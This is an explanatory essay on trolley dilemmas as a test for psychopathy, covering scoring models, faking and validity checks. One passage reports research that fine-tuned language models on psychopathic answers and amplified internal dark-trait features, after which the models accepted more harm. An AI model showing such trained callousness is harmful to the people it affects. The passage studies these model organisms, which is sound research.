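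A correlation near zero does not prove that nobody gives the sacrificial answer out of concern for others. If callous people and unusually caring people both say yes, their other opinions will cancel out in the average. Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy and still found no link with concern for others, but a short questionnaire can only partly remove the effect of callousness. Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and others replied in 2018 that sacrificial answers do reflect concern for the greater good. Some of the best support for their argument comes from Kahane's own next study.

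### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues observed that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It permits people to harm the innocent when that produces the best outcome, which they called instrumental harm. It also demands that people promote everyone's welfare equally, even at great cost to themselves, which they called impartial beneficence. Trolley dilemmas involve instrumental harm and mostly leave out impartial beneficence.

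The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale consists of nine statements, chosen from an initial 77. Four concern instrumental harm, such as the claim that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as the claim that people ought to give a kidney to somebody who needs it. In a sample of 282 online volunteers, the two sets of statements correlated at only .14 and were associated with quite different traits.

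| Measure | Correlation with instrumental harm | Correlation with impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Primary psychopathy | .30 | .09 (not significant) |
| Sympathy for other people | −.16 | .33 |
| Identification with all humanity | −.19 | .33 |
| Imaginary gift to charity | .03 (not significant) | .40 |
| Agreement with a statement of utilitarianism | .16 | .37 |
| Approval of three footbridge-type sacrifices | .32 | .21 |

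Psychopathic traits were associated with the willingness to harm but not with the concern for everybody. The last row matters most for a trolley test, because approval of the sacrifices was associated with both. This differs from the 2015 result and puzzled Kahane and colleagues, who suggested that the wording might explain it. The new dilemmas asked whether somebody called Adam should push, while the old ones asked about "you".

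They also sorted the volunteers by whether they scored above or below the midpoint on each half of the scale. Fifty people scored high on both halves, and 47 scored high on instrumental harm alone. These two groups judged the sacrifices about equally wrong, so their answers to the dilemmas alone could not have distinguished them. On this rough sorting, about half of the people comfortable with harming one person to save many also had an above-average commitment to strangers. Few were close to being full utilitarians, though, since only 4% of the sample averaged five or more on the seven-point scale.

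Kahane and colleagues gave the scale to 81 moral philosophers, mostly graduate students and researchers, and found a correlation of .75 between its two halves. People who have worked through utilitarianism tend to accept both parts of it or neither. Someone outside philosophy who says yes to the footbridge question has probably never done this, so little can be inferred from the answer about the rest of their moral outlook.

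The scale is limited as evidence about the two routes. People who enjoy effortful thinking scored no higher on either half and were no more willing to approve the sacrifices. This counts against a reasoning route, though people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it. The four statements about harm are also no better than the dilemmas at identifying psychopaths, since their .30 correlation with psychopathy is well within the range that dilemma studies have reported.

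### Process dissociation

In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) kept the dilemmas but changed the scoring. They adapted process dissociation, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby had developed for memory research, to try to measure a person's concern for outcomes and their resistance to doing harm separately, instead of treating more of one as less of the other.

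The method needs two versions of every story. In the conflict version of the crying-baby dilemma, soldiers will kill everybody in the hiding place unless someone smothers the baby. In the no-conflict version, the soldiers will only capture the group and make them work in quarries. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about the first version, but both should refuse to smother the baby in the second, because a death is worse than forced labour.

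Process dissociation then assumes that each answer arises in one of three ways:

- With probability U, the outcome decides. The person accepts the harm in the conflict version and rejects it in the no-conflict version.
- If the outcome does not decide, then with probability D an objection to doing harm decides. The person rejects the harm in both versions.
- If neither decides, the person accepts the harm in both versions.

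It follows that people reject harm in conflict dilemmas with probability (1 − U) × D, and in no-conflict dilemmas with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives U, and dividing the first by (1 − U) then gives D.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict dilemmas rejected | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No-conflict dilemmas rejected | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| U (concern for outcomes) | .9 − .4 = .5 | .5 − .4 = .1 |
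| D (objection to harm) | .4 ÷ (1 − .5) = .8 | .4 ÷ (1 − .1) = .44 |

An ordinary trolley test uses only the first row, where Anna and Ben each accepted six sacrifices out of ten. But when the harm would achieve too little, Anna nearly always refuses, while Ben accepts it half the time. Conflict dilemmas alone can't distinguish them because they give only one number, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns. The no-conflict dilemmas provide the second number needed.

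Conway and Gawronski found some evidence that U and D reflect different things. A distracting mental task lowered only U, and a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised only D. The distraction result fits poorly with Tinghög's larger study, which found no such effect on people's answers.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, gave six pairs of dilemmas to 1,170 Chinese undergraduates. Primary psychopathy correlated with a lower D (−.15) and had no relationship with U (−.03). Secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and antisocial side, also correlated with a lower D (−.12) and with a very slightly higher U (.06), although the researchers had expected it to lower both. The .06 correlation is statistically significant because the sample is so large, but it accounts for less than half a percent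 of the variation in U.

So callous students accept more sacrifices because they object less to harm, and they show no sign of caring more about the number of lives saved. Polish prisoners with high PCL-R scores had shown the same pattern in Łuczak and Tanaś's study. But the better scoring method does not make the dilemmas a better test. The correlation of −.15 with D is about as weak as the average of .16 for ordinary sacrificial answers. A correlation this small is too weak for screening people, though six pairs of stories may be too few to measure D well.

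The no-conflict stories are also less clear-cut than the method requires. Wu and colleagues' students accepted 46% of the harms in the conflict versions and 32% in the no-conflict versions, which everyone is supposed to refuse. Either a third of these answers came from people who did not object to pointless harm, or many students thought some of the harms were justified. U has a similar problem. A selfish person might smother a baby to save his own life but not to avoid being sent to the quarries, and the formula would count this as concern for the greater good.

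*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared the dilemmas with other measures among 277 online participants who completed every task. It used a statistical method that discards any measure that adds little to a prediction. To predict psychopathy, the method kept gender, age and two empathy scores, one of which reflects pleasure at other people's suffering, and discarded both kinds of dilemma. Answers to conflict dilemmas did help to predict Machiavellianism.

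Lulla and colleagues then tried to give the same traits to language models. They trained seven models on the most psychopathic possible answers to a psychopathy questionnaire and gave them ten dilemmas of each kind. Training raised the share of harms the models accepted from 49.6% to 70.6% in conflict dilemmas and from 22.3% to 50.2% in no-conflict dilemmas. With these averages in the formulas, D falls from .69 to .37, while U falls only from .27 to .20. The models had become more willing to accept harm in general, and their answers gave no more weight to saving lives. In a follow-up, *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened internal features linked to dark traits in one model. It accepted more harm in both kinds of dilemma, but its answers to five trolley-type items did not change. Language models learn from human writing, so these results may reflect how people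 write about psychopaths more than how psychopaths think.

### The CNI model

Process dissociation does not separate moral judgment from a general preference for acting or not acting. In nearly every trolley dilemma, the sacrificial answer means doing something and the refusal means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes getting involved will look like a deontologist, and a person who likes to act will look like a utilitarian. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model, which separates this preference from sensitivity to consequences and to moral norms.

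The CNI model requires four versions of each story. In two of them, the action breaks a rule against harm, such as the one against killing. In the other two, the action follows a rule that requires helping, such as the duty to save a life. Within each pair, the action does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other, as when saving one person leads to several other deaths.

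Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* why the switch case needs extra versions. If someone would divert the trolley whether it saved five people or only one, the number of lives saved does not affect their answer, so it makes little sense to call that answer utilitarian. Dickinson's respondents with dark traits are a real example, since they were more willing than others to pull a lever that exchanged one set of deaths for an equal number.

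In the model, a person decides by consequences with probability C, acting only if acting does more good than harm. Otherwise, the person follows the moral rule with probability N, refusing to kill and agreeing to save. If the person uses neither, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. An I above .5 means a general preference for inaction.

The table shows how often people would act in each version. Group A has C = .3, N = .5 and I = .6. Group B has the same C and I, but its N is only .2, so moral rules influence its answers less.

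| Version | Probability of acting | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing does more good than harm (the usual trolley case) | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 44% | 52% |
| Killing does more harm than good | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 14% | 22% |
| Saving does more good than harm | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 79% | 66% |
| Saving does more harm than good | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 49% | 36% |

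Researchers calculate C, N and I from the four percentages. For Group A, the first row minus the second gives C, which is .44 − .14 = .30. The fourth row minus the second, divided by (1 − C), gives N, which is .35 ÷ .70 = .50. The second row then gives I, because .14 is 40% of the .35 left over when neither consequences nor rules determine the answer. Real answers rarely fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the three values that make the observed answers most likely. With four percentages and only three unknowns, the model can fit badly, so researchers also check its fit.

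Group B accepts more trolley sacrifices than Group A, even though it cares no more about consequences. Group B is also less willing to save people, but trolley questions can't show this because all the trolley cases belong in the first row.

Psychopathic people seem to resemble Group B. Luke, Neumann and Gawronski tested 443 people in a preregistered study, *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*. Higher psychopathy went with a lower N, and the interpersonal and affective traits, such as manipulativeness and lack of guilt, were independently linked to it. Psychopathy had no reliable relationship with C or I. Wu and colleagues note that in this study the impulsive and antisocial traits had a borderline positive link with C, similar to their own small result for secondary psychopathy.

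PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding* describes another study, by a team including the psychologist Mariola Paruzel-Czachura. People with higher psychopathy scores again gave more sacrificial answers, but the researchers, using the CNI model, did not find a dependable link between psychopathy and sensitivity to consequences. In a discussion on the philosophy site Minds Online, the model's developers had reported that in their early analyses, psychopathic respondents were less sensitive to consequences than other people, less sensitive to norms, and more willing to act regardless of either. These results differ on sensitivity to consequences, but none of them suggests that callous people give sacrificial answers out of a stronger general concern for the greater good.

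Studies that use only conflict dilemmas reveal little about why people accept the sacrifice. Hauser and colleagues found that different groups of PCL-R items predicted different answers. They began with 22 dilemmas and dropped the seven that their 60 offenders found easiest, which made sense for a study of difficult choices. But the remaining dilemmas are all ambiguous in the same way as the footbridge dilemma, so the results do not show why a particular trait led a man to say yes.

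### Objections to the CNI model

In a comment on Minds Online, the developers also acknowledged that the original set had too few dilemmas to estimate C, N and I for a single person, so the model could only compare groups. In 2020, Körner, Deutsch and Gawronski adapted it to measure individual differences by using a longer set. Screening people for psychopathy with it would require all those dilemmas and a fitted statistical model, not just one question about a bridge.

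Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin object to the model itself. Their 2021 paper *Consequences, norms, and inaction* points out that the model relies on people giving apparently perverse answers, such as approving a killing that does more harm than good. People may give these answers because the story is unclear about which rule applies or which outcome is worse. If so, psychopathic people's low N may come from reading ambiguous stories differently rather than from their attitude to moral rules. In earlier work, Baron and Goodwin asked people which rules applied to some of the stories, and many named rules that contradicted the designers' assumptions.

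Gawronski and colleagues conceded in 2020 that researchers should pay more attention to individual stories and that some of the model's labels were misleading. For instance, a general preference for inaction could come from the rule "first, do no harm". But they defended the model as a description of how answers vary between the four versions, not of the thinking behind them. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens what anyone can conclude about psychopaths. A low N then means that a person's answers change less than usual between stories about killing and stories about saving. The person might be ignoring the rules, rejecting them or misreading the story. The high rate of acceptance in Wu and colleagues' no-conflict stories suggests that the ambiguity Baron and Goodwin describe is a real problem.

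The finding that psychopathic people object less to harm is still fairly secure because it does not depend on the CNI model alone. Process dissociation, the Oxford scale and the Polish prison study also support it, although they share some weaknesses, such as small effects and hypothetical questions.

### Does it matter who says yes?

Some readers took Bartels and Pizarro's results as an embarrassment for utilitarianism, since callous people seemed to give the answers it recommends. The philosopher Tyler Paytas defended utilitarianism in a 2014 article whose title begins *Sometimes Psychopaths Get It Right*. A person with bad motives can still give the correct answer, just as a greedy accountant can add correctly.

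John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves another person from drowning does the right thing whether they act from duty or in the hope of a reward, but that the motive affects what we should think of the rescuer. On this view, a callous man and a compassionate woman who would both push someone off the footbridge are equally right, though we can still think much worse of the man.

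Bartels and Pizarro wrote that the characteristics of a theory's supporters cannot settle whether the theory is true, and that their results did not show that endorsing utilitarianism is pathological. They allowed that emotional detachment might be valuable in the emergencies the dilemmas describe. But they argued that because such emergencies are rare, a person's answers to the dilemmas are a poor guide to the quality of their everyday moral judgment.

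A critic of utilitarianism could still argue that if emotional responses help people notice that an act is wrong, and people who lack those responses are more likely to approve of pushing, this might be some evidence that the push is wrong. This argument works only if the missing emotion is a kind of moral perception. Utilitarians who follow Greene think it is closer to a bias, and a study of who says yes can't show which view is right. Greene's side has the same problem when it argues that refusals are unreliable because they come from emotion.

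Nineteen of the philosophers in Kahane and colleagues' sample called themselves utilitarians of some kind, and they scored higher than the other philosophers on both willingness to harm and concern for strangers. A trolley test that counted the push as a sign of psychopathy would probably flag many of them for holding a moral theory that also calls for giving away much of their income.

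## How respondents can game the test

The error rates worked out earlier assume that everybody answers honestly. An honest answer can still lead to an error, as when a utilitarian philosopher is wrongly flagged for saying she would push, but psychopaths may also lie.

The objection rests on three claims. First, nearly everyone knows which answer to the footbridge question sounds decent. Second, respondents can give that answer without having to act on it, and nobody can check what they would really do, because the story is imaginary. Third, psychopathy is partly defined by lying and manipulation, so psychopaths are unusually willing to give a false answer. If all three claims hold, the test will miss psychopaths who care what the tester thinks of them and flag only those who don't, along with honest people who favour the push. Publicity makes the problem worse, because anyone who has read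 a headline about the riddle that reveals psychopaths knows which answer to avoid.

An answer can mislead a tester without being a lie. In deliberate faking, respondents know they would push but say otherwise to hide something. Ordinary self-presentation, in which people shade their answers to suit whoever is listening, is milder and much more common, and many would not call it lying. Some people also refuse to engage with the story, for example by insisting that the trolley must have an emergency brake.

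When psychopathic people fake their answers, the test misses them. Self-presentation changes the answers of both psychopathic and ordinary people, so it can cause false alarms as well as missed cases. A person who won't engage gives the tester nothing to score.

### Which answer people approve of

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested how people judge someone who gives a sacrificial answer. The researchers told American online workers that another person had either refused the sacrifice because killing is simply wrong, or accepted it because it is better to save five lives than one. The workers then played a trust game, in which each had a small sum and could send any share of it to that person. The researchers multiplied whatever was sent, and the other person decided how much to return, so sending a large share only makes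 sense if you expect the other person to be fair.

| Story | Share sent to someone who refused | Share sent to someone who accepted | Preferred partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 63% | 40% | Refuser (80% of workers) |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% | Refuser (74%) |
| Trapdoor: drop the man onto the track by flipping a switch | 67% | 56% | Refuser (65%) |
| Switch | 53% | 59% | No significant preference |
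| Soldier: kill a trapped comrade whom the enemy will otherwise torture to death | 51% | 64% | Accepter (59%) |

A sacrificial answer to the footbridge dilemma damages a person's reputation. Even the workers who said they would push did not consistently prefer a partner who agreed with them. The gap is smaller in the trapdoor version, but that result still suggests that people dislike more than the physical shove. The page *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's replication database lists one replication, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets, as successful. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) questions how far the preference extends, but describes the earlier evidence for it as consistent.

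A respondent can't look good just by refusing to kill in every story, because the answer people approve of varies. In an experiment with 740 people, 70% preferred as a partner the person who refused to push in the footbridge case, while 64% preferred the person who would divert the trolley in the switch case. In a story about a soldier, people sent more money to the person who would kill. But in the two trolley cases, most people give the approved answer themselves, so a respondent can look good by copying the majority.

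In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that people benefit from taking the deontological position because it makes them look more trustworthy. This applies to anybody, but other people's trust is especially useful to a manipulative person.

One finding complicates the claim that everybody knows the approved answer. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to make each sacrifice, and how many people out of 100 would find it morally acceptable. Both groups gave higher ratings for others' acceptance than for their own likelihood of making the sacrifice. People may overestimate how favorably others will view a sacrificial answer. They may also think others would excuse an act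 they couldn't bring themselves to do, which would be compatible with knowing that refusal looks better.

### Shading the answer to suit the audience

A bad reputation affects the test only if people foresee it and adjust their answers. Rom and Conway (2018) found in *The strategic moral self* that people do both. Rom's doctoral dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, describes the seven studies in detail.

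In the first study, some participants read that a student called Brad had either agreed or refused to smother the crying baby, and rated his character. On a seven-point scale of warmth, Brad scored 5.0 if he refused and 4.0 if he agreed. Other participants answered the dilemma themselves and guessed how a stranger would rate them. Those who refused expected 5.2 and those who agreed expected 3.4, so they anticipated the penalty for agreeing and, if anything, overestimated it. A third group rated their own warmth, and those who would smother the baby did not rate themselves significantly colder than those who would not.

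Of the 100 participants who answered the dilemma, 72 accepted the sacrifice. Many of them expected that answer to make them look cold, but they gave it on an anonymous website, where looking cold had no consequences.

Rom and Conway then varied what the audience wanted. In one study, 200 people imagined an interview for a job as a military doctor, which included a question about letting one patient die so that his organs could save five others. Average acceptance on a seven-point scale was 4.4 when the job description emphasised toughness and independence, and 3.2 when it emphasised sensitivity to patients. Participants correctly identified which answer each interviewer preferred.

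People may not have been pretending, because reading about sensitive doctors might have made them feel more protective of a patient. To distinguish pretence from a real change in feeling, a further study asked 200 other people for a private answer as well as a public one. They imagined competing for a prestigious fellowship whose sponsors wanted either warm or competent scholars.

| What the sponsors valued | Answer the applicant thought they wanted | Private answer | Answer given to the interviewers |
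|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Competence | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

Higher numbers mean greater acceptance of the harm. The private answers were nearly the same in both groups, so the sponsors' values changed only what people were willing to say. Applicants who wanted to seem warm lowered their answers by almost a whole point.

The fellowship was imaginary and each applicant earned 25 cents. They also gave all three answers in the same sitting, so they could easily have guessed that the researchers were interested in how the answers differed. But Rom based the scenario on a real fellowship application, in which she faced a moral dilemma and tried to work out which answer the panel expected.

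The competence results are as much a problem for a psychopathy test as the warmth results. If an employer advertises for decisive people and then asks the footbridge question, ordinary applicants have a reason to say they would push. The test would count those answers as signs of psychopathy, even though the applicants were only trying to seem decisive.

A respondent can also soften a sacrificial answer without changing it. In another experiment by Everett and colleagues, people had a higher opinion of someone who would push if he said the decision had been very difficult, though they did not send him significantly more money. Rom and Conway found in their last study that a suitable explanation could partly make up for a trait the answer seemed to lack, so a person who accepts the harm can seem warmer by describing how much it upsets him. This would not help on a test that records only yes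 or no, but it would help with someone who hears the explanation, such as a date.

Asking people how honest they are probably wouldn't identify those who adjust their answers. *Integrity and Moral Flexibility*, an experiment with 433 participants, links claiming high integrity with changing one's moral judgments to appear principled.

### Following the group

People also adjust their answers to match those of other respondents. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017), people answered trolley-type dilemmas, some after seeing made-up figures for how others had answered. Those who saw the figures moved towards a majority that refused the sacrifice, but moved little or not at all towards a majority that accepted it. Bostyn and Roets suggested that people are reluctant to join a majority that accepts the sacrifice because others see those who accept it as untrustworthy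 and lacking in empathy.

If this is right, fewer people should say they would push when they answer with others present. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Asymmetric Effect*, found that the mere presence of another person produced more refusals. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska gave 120 people dilemmas on a video call, either alone or with strangers whom the researchers had told what to say. The strangers' answers influenced participants on half of the dilemmas.

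The asymmetry is less certain. Experiments in Russia found the reverse: people moved more towards a majority that accepted the harm. Hennig and Rebholz pointed out in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* that Bostyn and Roets never asked for people's answers before showing them the figures, so their data could not show that anybody had strategically changed an answer. Hennig and Rebholz designed an experiment that records people's answers both before and after they see the figures.

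In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had participants rate moral decisions alone and again after seeing other people's ratings. Participants tended to move towards the group's ratings, and those with utilitarian inclinations moved further and more often than those with deontological ones. If this holds for trolley questions in general, seeing a group refuse to sacrifice someone would sway the people whose sacrificial answers the test depends on.

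The reason for their greater conformity is unclear. Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022), a blog post about the finding, suggests that people who add up outcomes may converge because they are all doing the same sum, not because they are giving in to social pressure. Either way, the test result would depend on who else was in the room.

### Refusing the question

Researchers usually force respondents to choose. Outside the laboratory, people can argue with the question instead. They look for another way to stop the trolley, object that no person's body could be heavy enough to stop it, or say that they would be too panicked to do anything. In one online forum discussion, a participant who had watched people face the dilemma more than a hundred times reported that many kept arguing even after he had closed every loophole. He took it as a sign that they did not want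 any considered standard for hard choices.

Others in the discussion thought dodging was prudent, because either answer could be taken out of context and used against you. One commenter compared the question to the traps people set for politicians. Another suggested that recoiling from the question signals to potential friends and partners that you find killing too horrible to consider. On this view, dodging is the safest signal, because even a firm no leaves five people dead.

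This evidence is anecdotal, and the man who started the discussion later admitted he should have collected proper data first. But the prudential explanation is plausible, and it leaves a tester with no good way to score a dodge. Counting it as a refusal lets anyone pass by changing the subject. Counting it as suspicious flags cautious people and those who find the story silly. Leaving it out gives no result for the people most careful about what they reveal.

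Some people who answer may not take the question seriously. Mad in America's *Are Psychology Tests Still Useful When We Mock Them?* summarises a 2014 article in *The Atlantic* in which researchers admitted that trolley questions almost always make participants giggle. The psychologist Peter McGraw told the magazine that the laughter might be a problem for anyone using the questions to study moral judgment. Someone who answers "push him" as a joke would still fail a psychopathy test based on these questions.

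### Do psychopathic people hide their answers?

Bartels and Pizarro found a link between psychopathy and students' answers, whereas earlier studies of diagnosed psychopaths had mostly found none. They conjectured that diagnosed psychopaths may be highly motivated to hide their real views and give whatever answers they think will make them seem average, because they fear that unusual ones could affect their treatment or their time in custody. Students have no such worry, and may not realise that their answers are unusual.

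The conjecture is reasonable but fits the offender studies only partly. Glenn and colleagues found no significant link among community volunteers, who had no sentence to worry about. The Dutch patients and the Wisconsin prisoners did have a motive to hide, yet the psychopaths in both studies said yes about as often as the other men or more often, which is not what one would expect if they were trying to look harmless. They may have trusted the researchers' promises, or had a different idea of what an average man would say.

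Concealment is also too convenient an explanation, because any study that finds no link with psychopathy can be explained by saying that the psychopaths hid their views, and any study that finds one by saying that they answered frankly. Testing the idea requires separate evidence that people are trying to look good.

Bartels and Pizarro gave their students a ten-item scale of social desirability, the tendency to answer in ways that others will approve of. Scores on it correlated −.43 with psychopathy and −.15 with sacrificial answers. Students with psychopathic traits were therefore less inclined than others to present themselves favourably. The correlation with Machiavellianism was stronger, at −.54, so manipulative students were also willing to admit to the trait, at least when they had nothing to lose by it.

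The same figures suggest that the correlation between psychopathic traits and sacrificial answers (.38) is not just a result of students denying both to look good. If it were, it should be about .06, the product of social desirability's correlations with each (.43 × .15). When Bartels and Pizarro controlled for gender and social desirability, the link barely weakened, and social desirability had almost no connection of its own with the answers (.02).

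So the wish to look good did not create the link among students. But this doesn't show that the test would be hard to fake, because the students had no reason to fake. Controlling for social desirability adjusts for how much people flattered themselves during the study, and they would have much more reason to do so in a job interview.

### The evidence on psychopathy questionnaires

Psychologists have worried for decades that people can also distort their answers on psychopathy questionnaires. The best reply comes from *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles*, a meta-analysis by Ray, Hall and colleagues of 45 studies in which people completed both a psychopathy questionnaire and a scale meant to detect distorted answers. Some of these scales detect faking good, often by counting claims to improbable virtue. Others detect faking bad, which means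 exaggerating one's problems, typically by counting reports of bizarre or very rare symptoms.

| | Correlation with faking good | Correlation with faking bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy score | −.11 | .27 |
| Callous and interpersonal traits | .00 | .07 (not significant) |
| Impulsive and antisocial traits | −.16 | .32 |

The faking-good correlations are zero or slightly negative, but they should be positive if psychopathic people habitually made themselves look better on questionnaires. Ray and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathic traits are often willing to admit unflattering things, and that fears about self-report had been overstated. They found no significant difference between prison or clinical samples and community ones, though individual results varied a great deal.

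Their review also weakens the idea that psychopaths are especially skilled at deceiving testers. In earlier studies, people with high questionnaire scores said they were more willing to fake mental illness and more confident of succeeding, but they did not succeed significantly more often. However, faking an illness is harder than saying one would not push a man off a bridge, which takes almost no skill.

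The results transfer poorly to the situations in which people imagine using a trolley test. Nearly all the participants were promised confidentiality, and often anonymity, and had no obvious reason to distort their answers. Ray and colleagues say their findings do not rule out more distortion when something is at stake, such as a parole decision. They add that people with extreme psychopathy might behave differently from those with moderate traits.

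A negative correlation between psychopathy scores and scores for faking good does not by itself show that psychopaths answer honestly. It could come from psychopaths who admit their faults or from psychopaths who hide them well. A callous man who lies on both questionnaires gets a low psychopathy score and a high score for faking good, which pushes the correlation below zero. Ray and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude this possibility, because there is no independent record of the true answers. They do cite a study in which people's descriptions of their own psychopathic traits agreed considerably with descriptions by others who knew them, which suggests that people are fairly often frank when their answers have no consequences for them.

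The questionnaire that Bartels and Pizarro used was not among those in the meta-analysis, though it correlates at .71 to .78 with the ones that were. The difference between questionnaires and dilemmas matters more. People can tell that agreeing with an item about enjoying fist-fights looks bad. The footbridge question is less obvious to anyone who hasn't heard of the dilemma's use as a test for psychopathy, because a yes can also seem sensible. Fewer people might therefore have a reason to fake their answers, which is probably the trolley test's strongest advantage here. But this advantage would shrink each time somebody published the test.

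### What faking does to the error rates

A moderate amount of faking would make the trolley test useless. In the earlier example of 10,000 adults, 100 of whom are psychopathic, a test with the average correlation of .16 flagged 19 psychopathic people and 981 others, so about 2% of the flagged people were psychopathic. If half of those 19 realised what the question was for and said they would not push, while everybody else answered as before, the test would flag about 9.5 psychopathic people and 981 others. The positive predictive value would fall to 9.5 ÷ 990.5, just under the 1% base rate, so flagged people would be no more likely than anyone else to be psychopathic.

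The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of faking and for the more favourable correlation of .38. At that correlation, the test flagged 39 psychopathic people and 961 others when nobody faked.

| Share of flagged psychopaths who switch to refusing | Predictive value (.16) | Predictive value (.38) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| A quarter | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Half | 1.0% | 2.0% |
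| Three quarters | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

With the stronger correlation, the test becomes uninformative when about three quarters of psychopathic respondents hide their willingness to push. If more hide it, a flagged person is less likely to be psychopathic than someone chosen at random, because most people who still admit they would push are honest and not psychopathic.

The calculation assumes that only psychopathic people fake. If half of all the flagged people switched to refusing, psychopathic or not, the test would flag only about 9.5 of the 100 psychopaths, along with 490.5 others, but its predictive value would still be 1.9%. Faking therefore lowers the predictive value only if psychopathic people hide their answers more than others do, and the evidence is thinnest on whether they do.

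### Testing faking directly

An instructed-faking study could directly test whether respondents can game trolley dilemmas. Researchers would ask the same people to answer once honestly and once as if they very much wanted to make a good impression, then check whether the test still distinguishes psychopaths from others. Psychologists have used induced faking with questionnaires. Ray and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Book and others on psychopathic traits and experimentally induced deception, in connection with the argument that psychopaths are more likely than others to present themselves favorably when applying for a job.

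On sacrificial dilemmas, Rom and Conway's fellowship study comes close to this design, since it recorded both what people privately thought and what they would tell an interviewer. It established that ordinary respondents can change their answers on request and know which way to change them. But it did not compare psychopathic applicants with others, and nobody could actually win a fellowship. Its results therefore don't show what share of psychopathic people would hide a sacrificial answer when something real was at stake, which is the number the table depends on.

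## Ways to make the test harder to fake

A tester can add scales that detect exaggerated virtue to ordinary trolley questions, or record how quickly people answer and how much they sweat. Forced-choice designs change the questions. Implicit association tests and money-sharing tasks replace the dilemmas, while virtual-reality tasks, in which people act out the choice, are closer to tests of behaviour. Most of the evidence on psychopathic people comes from tasks without a runaway trolley, so it is uncertain how well any of these remedies would transfer to trolley dilemmas.

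### Validity scales

A validity scale for faking good typically asks about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as losing one's temper. Someone who denies almost all of them is probably exaggerating their virtue. Such a scale adds a couple of minutes to the test, and Bartels and Pizarro's study included one with ten items.

A high score is a reason to distrust someone's answers, but it doesn't show what the honest answers would have been, so the tester can only discard the result or arrange a proper assessment. A careful faker can also avoid a high score by admitting to a bad temper while denying that he would push anyone. Ray and colleagues' meta-analysis provides little evidence about how many psychopathic job applicants such a scale would catch, because nearly all its participants answered confidentially.

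Because psychopathy is rare, a scale meant to catch fakers can mark far more honest people than psychopaths. In the example of 10,000 adults, with the average correlation of .16, the trolley test flags 19 of the 100 psychopathic people if everyone answers honestly. Suppose half of the 19 hide their willingness to push, and the tester adds a scale that catches 80% of fakers and wrongly marks 10% of honest people. About 9,000 people pass the trolley questions. The scale would mark about 900 honest people among them and about eight of the hidden psychopaths, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it marked would be a psychopath who had faked.

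### Response times and bodily measures

Lying may take longer than telling the truth, because the liar has to suppress one answer and produce another. A computer can easily record response times, but people also answer slowly because they read slowly or find the story difficult. A quick refusal could come from either somebody who finds the act unthinkable or a psychopath who decided beforehand what to say.

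A strict time limit might keep people from composing a respectable answer. Lahat, Gummerum and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive processing of moral and social judgements*, gave 30 offenders, 30 students and 24 other non-offenders a timed task about whether various acts were acceptable. They didn't compare psychopathic people with others, so the study can't show whether time pressure exposes psychopaths. In Tinghög's large study, time pressure didn't change how often people accepted a sacrifice, though those participants had no particular reason to hide their views.

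Bodily reactions are harder to control than words. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* describes a 1997 experiment in which James Blair and colleagues measured skin responses in 18 psychopathic men, all imprisoned for murder or manslaughter, and in a comparison group. The psychopaths reacted less than the comparison group to pictures of crying faces, but normally to threatening pictures, such as a coiled snake, and neutral ones, such as a rolling pin. A general lack of fear wouldn't explain this pattern, but it fits the idea that other people's distress affects psychopaths less.

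But the experiment used pictures, not dilemmas. When Fagan and colleagues measured students' skin responses during dilemmas, weak arousal did not explain the link between psychopathic traits and sacrificial answers. A weak reaction also doesn't prove that someone is lying, since a person can sincerely refuse to push without sweating. Koenigs's patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also sweated less than normal when they saw disturbing pictures, so a test that relied on skin responses could flag them too.

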